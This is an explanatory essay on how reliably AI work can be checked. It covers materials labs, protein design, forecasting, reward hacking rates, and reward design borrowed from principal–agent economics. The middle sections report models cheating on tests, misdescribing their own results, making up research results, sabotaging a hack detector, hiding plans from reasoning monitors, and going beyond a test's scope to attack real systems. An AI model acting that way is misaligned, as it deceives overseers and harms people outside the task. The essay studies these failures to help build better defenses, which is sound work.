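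Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023. He offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. This was a weak answer, because a mixture of known compounds can contain the same elements in the same proportions as a new compound. Ceder also said that a person could do a better refinement, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but an announcement of new materials still has to meet the usual standard.

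*Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They analyzed the remaining 40 patterns by hand, confirmed the A-Lab's conclusion for 36 and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

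As the record now stands, therefore, the A-Lab made 36 of its targets, with no claim that they were new to science. The critics also counted 36 compounds, but coincidentally, since the two lists differ. The two sides still seem to disagree about how many identifications were sound. The A-Lab team had better data for judging this, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not regard their own fits as definitive. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as making a target. A disordered product can have the right elements and nearly the right structure, yet lack the ordering that would have made it a new compound.

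Nobody seriously disputed the instrument's readings. The software had to infer the compounds' identities from those readings, and some of its identifications were wrong or uncertain. The claim that the compounds were new failed completely. A better X-ray instrument could not have prevented this, because whether a compound is new depends on what other chemists have already made.

Several members of the A-Lab team have since worked on the identification problem. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for every plausible combination of known compounds that fits a pattern. If several fit, it lists them all so that an expert or a further measurement with another instrument can settle which is right. In one test, the team mixed 20 powders from ingredients it had weighed out itself, so it knew what each contained. Dara identified all 20 from eight-minute scans,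 while a widely used commercial program identified 18.

Real products were harder. Fei and colleagues used the A-Lab to make 20 samples by heating pairs of ingredients. A human expert who could consult Dara's suggestions explained all the peaks in 16 of the patterns, compared with 15 for Dara alone and 7 for the commercial program. An explanation that accounts for every peak can still be wrong. Dara found that either of two oxides of chromium and manganese could explain one of the samples, and a scan of a few minutes could not reliably distinguish them.

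### Proteins that stick to their targets

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented laboratory tests of proteins that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose AI model, had helped design. The model used reasoning and ordinary computer code to design small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that a partner company made and tested 322 designs and found evidence of binding for 35 (10.9%).

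The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) breaks the result down by target. Eighteen of the successful designs bound IL-17A, eight bound VEGF-A, five bound PD-L1, three bound IL-7Rα and one bound TrkA. More than half of the successes involved a single target, so the overall success rate could have been quite different with other targets.

Binding to a chosen protein is an achievement, since most arrangements of amino acids would not do it, but a medicine has to do much more. IL-17A, for example, promotes inflammation by attaching to a receptor on the surface of cells. A designed protein could bind to the far side of IL-17A without blocking that attachment. It might also bind to other proteins in the body, break down too quickly or provoke an immune reaction. As oaoage notes, specificity, stability, biological activity and safety require later tests. Even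 if a design passes them, only a trial in patients can show whether it makes anybody healthier.

A company that wanted faster feedback could train a model to produce proteins that bind. A physical measurement of binding could be perfectly accurate, but binding would still be a proxy for a useful drug.

### How many checks fit into a day

The difference in speed between physical and software checks is easy to calculate. The number of checks in a day is

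machines × 86,400 / seconds per check

since a day has 86,400 seconds. A ten-second software test on 1,000 machines gives 8.64 million. A laboratory rig that needs half an hour for each sample gives 48.

| Check | In one day | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-second test on 1,000 machines | 8.64 million | about 32 billion |
| One rig that takes 30 minutes per sample | 48 | about 175,000 |
| One ten-year trial | none | 1 |

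If a model makes eight attempts at each problem in training, as in the earlier example, the software could score attempts at more than a million problems a day, while the rig could score attempts at six problems.

Real laboratories also need time for supplies and repairs. In its 2019 project, Ada took about 20 minutes per sample, which would be 72 a day without interruptions. But somebody had to restock it after every seven samples, and each campaign of 35 samples took nearly 30 hours, so it averaged about 28 a day. The A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day.

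Extra machines increase the number of checks but don't shorten the wait for the first result. Many teams could run ten-year trials at the same time, but each would have to wait ten years before using its results to design a second trial. The delay matters most when each step depends on the one before. CAMEO needed 19 cycles to find its best material. If each cycle had required a ten-year trial, the search would have taken 190 years.

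The amount of laboratory work that testing requires can be as serious a limit as delay. Dairaghi describes a team that used machine learning to screen possible crystals for about $2.50 in electricity per compound identified. The researchers selected only six to try in the laboratory and reported one new crystal. In 2023, Google DeepMind's researchers predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Trying each of those once would take about 287 years at the A-Lab's rate of 21 experiments a day, and the A-Lab needed about six recipes per target.

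The usual answer is to use a quicker proxy, as with Ada, or to choose experiments more carefully, as with CAMEO. Choosing experiments this way loses little if the algorithm searches well.

### When events settle the answer

Some physical and social outcomes arrive late but take almost no effort to check. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. The organizers don't need to perform an experiment; they wait until the date in the question and look up what happened.

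AI systems have become very good at forecasting. They took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

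As with the two estimates of catastrophic risk in the earlier example, a single event is usually weak evidence about which forecaster is better. One common way to compare two forecasters is

100 × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to whatever actually happened. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. One forecaster says 70% and the other says 60%. If the event happens, the better forecaster gains 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.6), or about 15 points. If it doesn't, the better forecaster loses about 29. On average the better forecaster gains about 2 points per question, but it would take some 350 similar questions before that lead reached twice its standard error.

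Contests can reach numbers like this by asking many short-term questions. They can't do this with questions about the 2040s until that decade arrives, and someone who forecasts next month's election well may be bad at predicting the effects of a new technology over 20 years. Researchers can get faster results by asking an AI model about past events, but the answers may have been in its training data.

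### Effects that nobody measured

A result can be correct and still leave out something important. Zhu and Cai call a system's work verifiable only if an overseer can also check its important side effects. This standard is demanding because somebody has to think of a side effect before anyone can measure it.

Ada's 2019 campaign is a harmless example. The robot photographed every film, but the search algorithm used only pseudomobility. For a while it concentrated on films with a lot of cobalt additive and long heating times, and the researchers wondered why these did well. They later saw in the photographs that heat had made films with moderate amounts of additive pull away from the glass, while films with more additive had resisted the damage. The algorithm had been responding to a defect that was not identifiable from pseudomobility alone.

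The later paper *A self-driving lab for solution-processed electrochromic thin films* (2025) made defects part of the target for films that change color under a voltage. Recipes that give denser color tend to produce more defects, so the researchers used photographs to estimate the damaged area of each film, and the algorithm looked for the best compromises between dense color and few defects. This works for a side effect that people already expect, but it would not help with one that appears only after a year in a window or one that harms the workers who make the film.

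The consequences can be fatal in medicine. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. A recording of the heart's electrical activity could accurately show that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, and doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, tested this expectation. Researchers took patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients given a drug.

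### What would have happened otherwise

A doctor who prescribed these drugs could easily have missed the harm. More than nine in ten patients on them survived the ten months, and some heart patients die whatever the treatment. Even a perfect record of deaths would not have revealed the drugs' effect without a similar group of people who did not take them.

The same difficulty arises whenever somebody judges an AI system's advice by its results. Suppose a factory follows an AI system's suggestion on one production line but not on a similar one. Both lines improve, perhaps because the factory has bought better steel, but the share of faulty parts falls from 5% to 4% on the first line and from 5% to 3% on the second. The advice probably did harm, even though the first line improved and the inspectors may have counted every faulty part correctly.

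Laboratories can often run a comparison easily. Kusne and colleagues compared CAMEO with random choice on the same wafer, so they could tell how much of its success came from the algorithm. The protein results are harder to interpret. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. The 35 successes were therefore partly due to those models.

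凤凰网 also notes that RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. That comparison favors RFdiffusion, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the targets. A fairer test would give both models the same targets, pass their shapes through the same later steps, and measure binding in the same way. Including shapes from a much simpler method would also help show how often the specialized tools succeed with almost any reasonable starting point.

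Randomized comparisons work best when there are many similar cases, such as patients, parts or proteins. They are much harder for large, unusual decisions. If a central bank follows an AI system's advice on interest rates, it can measure inflation a year later, but it can't repeat the year with a different rate. Economists can compare the country with others or with its own past, but their conclusions depend on how similar they believe those cases are.

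## Whether checks still work when AI systems are trained to pass them

An AI model in training changes in response to its check, unlike a drug in a trial, because training makes high-scoring attempts more common. A check that works well on the model's early attempts may therefore work badly on later ones, even if nobody has altered the check. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

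### How a small error rate grows

Take the earlier example of a hard problem on which 1% of a model's attempts are right. If the check passes all of those and also 1% of the wrong ones, then out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones pass and so do 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About half of the 199 accepted answers are therefore wrong. In general, if a share *p* of attempts are right and the check accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

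(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same check is much more useful on easier problems. If half the attempts are right, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. Someone who uses the check occasionally can allow for this difference by rereading the accepted answers to hard problems.

Training changes the mix of attempts. The table shows how, assuming each round makes every kind of attempt that passes the check ten times as common relative to the kinds that fail.

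| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong, but passes | Wrong, and fails | Share of wrong attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 9% |
| 2 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 48% | 47% | 5% | 91% |

The model's share of correct attempts rises from 1% to 48%, but a developer who looked only at the score would see it rise from 2% to 95%. The check caught 99% of wrong attempts at the start but catches only 9% after three rounds of training, because training has removed most of the mistakes it could detect.

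This example assumes that tricks and real solutions spread equally fast. A trick might spread faster, because one that fools the test program may work on every problem, while the solution to one problem may not help with the next. Developers can slow the spread of tricks by fixing the flaws they notice.

Problems that the model cannot solve without cheating are the worst case. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes by cheating, the cheating attempt is the only one that training reinforces, and it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

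### How often current models cheat

Researchers often measure cheating with impossible tasks. If a coding problem has no honest solution, any model that passes must have cheated, so nobody has to judge its intentions. The 45% rate for Claude Opus 4.7 that Bowkis and colleagues cite comes from such tasks. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's figures for five models, each tested with and without an instruction not to cheat.

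| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, each rate would have a standard error of up to about 8 points. The differences in the first column could then easily be chance, but Opus 4.7's drop to 12.5% would still be too large to be chance.

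Instructions not to cheat seem to have become more effective. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code but, when asked, disavowed such strategies and showed they knew users would not want them. In one set of trials, the cheating rate was 80% with or without a request not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. The effect still depends on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that an instruction not to cheat cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface. Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of cases without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

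Most real tasks are possible, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives figures from training. Another Claude model looked for episodes in which the model being trained tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judged whether the attempt had earned a reward. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On tasks that the most recent models shared, Anthropic's monitor flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

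The rewarded cases matter most because training reinforces them. Even at a rate as low as 0.06%, ten million episodes would include 6,000 rewarded cheats. The rate also leaves out any cheating that the monitoring model missed.

Computer-use tasks, in which the model operates a computer through its screen, were much worse. Some opened on a login page without supplying a password, so a model could earn the reward by guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks that had not had this flaw in training. All the models tried to guess login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious. An audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

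Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, seems to cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) found that it cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of tasks with a tempting shortcut, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. METR (2026) judged the same underlying model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, so it may cheat less because it can complete more tasks without cheating.

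But peralice also added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark that measures behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's better behavior may therefore be partly due to recognizing tests. In some runs that the grader at first seemed to have flagged by mistake, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

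Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of the values reliable.

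OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 does. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, taking actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. These cases include more than reward hacking, so the figure is not comparable with the cheating rates above.

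Studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The software company Cursor saw more cheating in more capable models, except OpenAI's, while a benchmark called SpecBench showed less cheating in more capable models. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict, since models that behave honestly on standard problems may cheat on harder versions.

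### Tests that pass bad work and fail good work

Software tests accept far more than 1% of bad work. In METR's comparison, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Suppose 60 of every 100 attempts pass, 30 of those are unacceptable, and all 40 that fail are unacceptable too. The tests then accept 30 of the 70 unacceptable attempts, or 43%. The rate for fixes that don't work would be lower, because the maintainers rejected some fixes only for being untidy. Training on such tests doesn't reward a model for writing tidy code or for avoiding damage that the tests don't cover.

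OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject working solutions. In training, such tests can deny a model rewards it deserved, and they can also reward it for looking up the answer. For example, if the tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, every honest attempt will probably fail, but an attempt that finds the original programmer's fix online will pass.

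Models do look up answers. Rogero cites a June 2026 study in which Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems. The auditor concluded that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. Reusing a published fix is usually acceptable in programming, but a score earned that way is weak evidence of how well the model would repair a bug that nobody has fixed before.

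FrontierCode, whose criteria were written by maintainers, is stricter. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode's Diamond problem set, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. These scores are hard to compare with the best model's 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 in October because the benchmark version changed.

These low scores suggest that FrontierCode detects faults that ordinary tests miss. It would probably become less informative if developers used it as a training reward, because models would learn to meet the written criteria and the remaining faults would increasingly be ones that no maintainer had thought to mention.

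### How cheating can spread

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tests could affect a model's behavior well beyond those tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) began with a model that had learned only to predict text. In one version of the experiment, they taught it about reward hacks by mixing invented documents about them into ordinary training text at a rate of 1%. One such hack makes a test program report success without running the tests. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such hacks would work on them.

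The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversations but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked better. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model that breaks rules to earn rewards learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, while a model with permission to cheat does not. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well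 why it works.

The researchers made cheating easy on purpose, so the experiment shows that the problem can spread, but not how often it does in normal training. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tried to make the conditions more realistic. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, to approximate what might happen if a company did little to prevent hacking. In simulations, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" attacked computers outside its test to get an answer key. It also tried to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks.

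Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was in view and misbehavior would not have earned a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn rewards beyond the current task. This is reassuring about its aims but a serious problem for testing, because ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign that anything was wrong.

Some of the simulations were modeled on real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations.

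The check on this task was nearly perfect, since a program can easily confirm whether a model has produced the right data. But it did not examine how the model got the data. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to such incidents. They have shown that reward hacking can produce similar behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

### A power plant with one meter

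Physical checks can be gamed, just as test programs can. For example, an AI system might run a power plant and earn a reward for each megawatt-hour on the plant's output meter. The system could raise its reward by running the plant well, but it could also interfere with the meter or with the computer that stores the readings. If the meter records what the plant sells, the system could buy electricity elsewhere and resell it. All of these methods except the first would raise the reading without the plant generating more electricity.

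An accurate meter would measure how much electricity the system generates, but not the harm it causes other people in the process. The system might generate every megawatt-hour it reports while postponing maintenance, discharging hot water into a river or burning a dirtier fuel.

In the first kind of failure, the reward is based on an inaccurate measurement. An electricity reading passes through a sensor, a cable and a database before a training program uses it, and an AI system with access to any of these may be able to change the reading. A better meter can help with this, but not with the second kind of failure, which is choosing the wrong thing to measure.

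Engineers can detect some false readings by comparing them with a related measurement. Suppose a coal plant burns 1,000 tonnes of coal in a day, and each tonne releases 24 gigajoules of heat. The total is 24,000 gigajoules, or about 6,670 megawatt-hours. If the plant converts at most 40% of that heat into electricity, it can generate at most about 2,670 megawatt-hours. A meter reading of 3,200 megawatt-hours would imply an efficiency of 48%, so either the meter or the coal record must be wrong. The comparison is only a partial oracle, because it would not catch a false reading of 2,600 megawatt-hours.

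Companies have gamed accurate physical measurements. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped its diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test. The laboratory's instruments correctly showed the cars meeting the limit during the test, but on the road the cars could emit up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the difference by driving cars on roads with portable instruments attached.

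Most published cheating rates for AI systems concern software, so the case for physical checks rests largely on reasoning. Their main advantage is probably that they are slow. If a model finds a trick by chance once in a million attempts, the 1,000 machines in the earlier example, which run 8.64 million software tests a day, would reward it about nine times a day. A laboratory rig that tests 48 samples a day would take 57 years, on average, to reward it once.

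This advantage disappears if the model learns tricks elsewhere and uses them in the laboratory. Developers also train robots in software simulators to avoid slow physical practice. Rogero recalls an early example in which a virtual body exploited a bug in its simulator to slide instead of learning to walk. In another, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it, which made the person judging the video think it had succeeded.

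Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. Zhu and Cai list sensor errors, wear and irreversible consequences among the difficulties that physical systems add. A developer can delete a program that cheated on its tests, but can't delete the pollution a plant has already released while gaming its meter.

The power plant's overseers cannot measure everything the system might affect, but they can try to limit what it controls so that most harm would first appear close to the plant. This works best if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice and retrain the system. It is much less useful if the system could do irreversible damage, or escape the overseers' control, in a few steps.

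### What a strong reward does to unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a similar problem among human workers in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. For example, a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores may get better scores, but teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

In the simplest version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the result of task 1, though perhaps imprecisely, but not that of task 2. The employee will do a reasonable amount of both for a fixed salary. The employer can add a bonus, α, for each unit of the measured result. The best bonus is

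α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly further work on each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it. *C*₁₂ is how much working on one task adds to the burden of the other. In the denominator, σ² is the random variation in the measurement and *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, so the bonus should be smaller when the measurement is noisier.

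The numerator matters more here. If the two tasks compete for effort, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. Suppose *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are both 1, *C*₁₂ is 0.5 and the measurement has no noise. Without a bonus, an employee works 10 hours on each task. The measured task is worth 6 an hour to the employer. The last two columns give the total value of the work, minus the burden of changing the hours, for two values of the unmeasured task.

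| Bonus | Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Net value if unmeasured work is worth 6 an hour | Net value if it is worth 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 126 | 174 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 120 | 156 |

If both tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is 3, and a bonus of 6 is no better than none. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, any bonus makes things worse. The measurement here is perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't justify a strong reward.

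AI models don't get tired or worry about an uncertain income, so the comparison with human workers is only partial. But tasks can still compete, because each attempt has a limited length and training adjusts the same internal settings for every task. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that "seem to barely try at all" on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is consistent with competition between tasks, but the author is reporting an impression from using the models and suspects several causes.

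Work on one task can also make another easier, in which case *C*₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher. If practice at mathematics improves a model's reasoning about policy, developers should reward mathematics more strongly than the value of mathematics alone would justify. Evidence on how well skills carry over between tasks is mixed, so developers would have to find out which case applies to the tasks they care about.

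Holmström and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs, so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks and a large bonus, while another gets the hard-to-measure tasks and a salary. Similarly, a software company could train one model to make programs faster and ask another, never rewarded for speed, whether the changes are safe. The second model would have less incentive to overlook a dangerous shortcut, though it might make the same mistakes as the first.

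### Designing rewards that are harder to game

Developers can use more than one measurement, preferably from instruments that the AI system cannot reach. The grid operator's meter at the other end of the line is a better check on the power plant than a second meter connected to the plant's own computer. How the developer combines the readings also matters. If the plant sends out 100 megawatt-hours and a falsified meter shows 160, averaging that with an accurate meter gives 130, so tampering still raises the measured output. Taking the lower reading gives 100, but a broken meter that reads low would then penalize good work. Using several measures also helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments on automated alignment research, where improvements carried over to a new benchmark only if the agents had worked with more than one benchmark.

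Another remedy is to hide some of the tests. A model that can read a test can write a program that gives the right output for the inputs in that test and fails on all others. If the tests are hidden, it has to guess what they contain or solve the problem. But this only works if the model can't find a way to access the tests. Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Anthropic's training figures are more encouraging. They suggest that most attempts to find answers or hidden tests earned no reward.

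Hidden tests also become less reliable if developers use them as a reward, since training gradually reveals which solutions pass even if the model never sees the tests. Developers therefore need another set of tests that they use only to evaluate the finished model. If they repeatedly change the training until the model passes that set, it becomes less reliable too, though more slowly.

Weaker incentives can help even when the check stays the same. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied what happens when a model's answers become better and better suited to an imperfect reward. They used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, the true score followed the curve

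*d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection had moved the answers from the original model's, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the true score improves by 2.5 at *d* = 5 and is back where it started at *d* = 10. The imperfect score keeps rising throughout. Developers should therefore stop well before the reward reaches its maximum, but they need some better measurement to tell them when.

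Developers can also reward a model for admitting that it cannot do a task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1, and a cheat has a 10% chance. If admitting failure earns 0.2, the model does better on average by admitting failure than by cheating, but better still by making an honest attempt. If the cheat worked half the time, the reward for admitting failure would have to exceed 0.5 to stop the cheating, which would also make the model give up on tasks it could sometimes do. In experiments, allowing models to give up has reduced cheating substantially but not eliminated it.

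Audits can make cheating unprofitable without a careful look at every attempt. Let a pass earn 1 and a failure 0, and let reviewers examine a random share *q* of the passing attempts and give a penalty of *L* to any that cheated. A cheat that always passes the automatic check then earns, on average,

1 − *q*(1 + *L*)

The expected reward for cheating is less than the reward for an honest failure if the probability of being caught, *q*, is greater than 1 / (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty. With a penalty of 9, reviewers need to examine just over 10% of passing attempts if they recognize every cheat they examine, or just over 20% if they recognize only half.

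The calculation no longer holds if models learn to cheat in ways reviewers can't recognize. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can often find plans to cheat in it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they made such a monitor part of the reward, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing their intentions in the written reasoning. Developers can therefore gain more from a monitor by leaving it out of the reward and using its findings to fix the tasks.

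Another difficulty is that models can recognize audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, signs inside the model indicated that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misalignment that severe. Audits of real use, like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, are harder to recognize but can find a problem only after the system is in use.

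Audits of the training tasks avoid this difficulty because they look for flaws in the task, not in the model's character. Anthropic had tested its computer-use environments for loopholes before training Mythos 5.1, but it used older models that could not find some of the hacks. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. It has since removed the faulty environments until it can fix them. It also found that weaker models given much more computing time and specially written instructions can find more of the hacks that stronger models will later use. This is useful because developers have to check the tasks before the model that will train on them exists.

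## How checkability should affect the autonomy an AI system is given

Managers had to decide how much freedom to give workers long before anyone faced that choice with AI systems. A manager who can see a worker's results has less reason to watch how the worker gets them. Organizational researchers have studied when it makes sense to judge workers by results, and what managers can do when they can see neither the work nor its results.

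### Watching the work or measuring the result

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes a company that distributed spare parts. Its warehouse had about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. Foremen there watched people work, checked each worker's daily output and gave orders. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Buyers asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered how reliable each had been and chose one. They didn't need to know how a manufacturer made a part, because competing bids indicated a fair price and the company could inspect samples of the deliveries.

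Comparing 22 people with 1,400 exaggerates the difference, because the 1,400 includes the workers who carry the boxes. It is fairer to compare how much each overseer could handle. Purchasing dealt with about 136 manufacturers per employee, while the warehouse had about eight workers per manager. That gap is still large, although the manufacturers had their own managers. The buyers' method also worked less well when only one or two manufacturers could make a part, because the buyers learned much less from the bids and had to examine the contract in detail.

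Ouchi sorts jobs by whether managers can measure the result and whether they know which steps lead to a good one.

| | Managers know which steps work | Managers don't know which steps work |
|---|---|---|
| They can measure the result | Apollo moon program: either method is possible | Fashion boutique: measure each buyer's sales and markdowns |
| They can't easily measure the result | Tin-can factory: watch the process | Research laboratory: choose people carefully |

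A clear result justifies leaving someone to work unsupervised only if the organization can tolerate a bad one. Nobody can write rules for picking next season's dresses, so a boutique leaves its buyers alone and looks at what sells. The Apollo program also had a clear result, since the capsule either returned from the moon or did not, but a single failure would have been too serious, so hundreds of controllers monitored every step.

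The value of a discovery made in a research laboratory may take fifty years to become clear. Ouchi says such laboratories rely on long training that gives people the right values as well as the right skills. AI companies also try to instill values in their models, but ordinary tests may not reveal whether they succeeded, as with Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus".

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) makes a similar distinction among government agencies. In what Wilson calls a craft organization, such as an army at war, managers can't see the work but can see what it achieves. A general can't watch every platoon but soon learns whether it has taken the hill, so junior officers have a lot of discretion. In peacetime, a general can watch every drill but can't see whether the drills would win a war, and the army accumulates procedures. Police forces and schools are harder still to oversee, because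 their managers see little of the daily work or its results. Wilson's *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (1993) compares such agencies with private schools, colleges and hospitals, whose goals are also hard to turn into a test.

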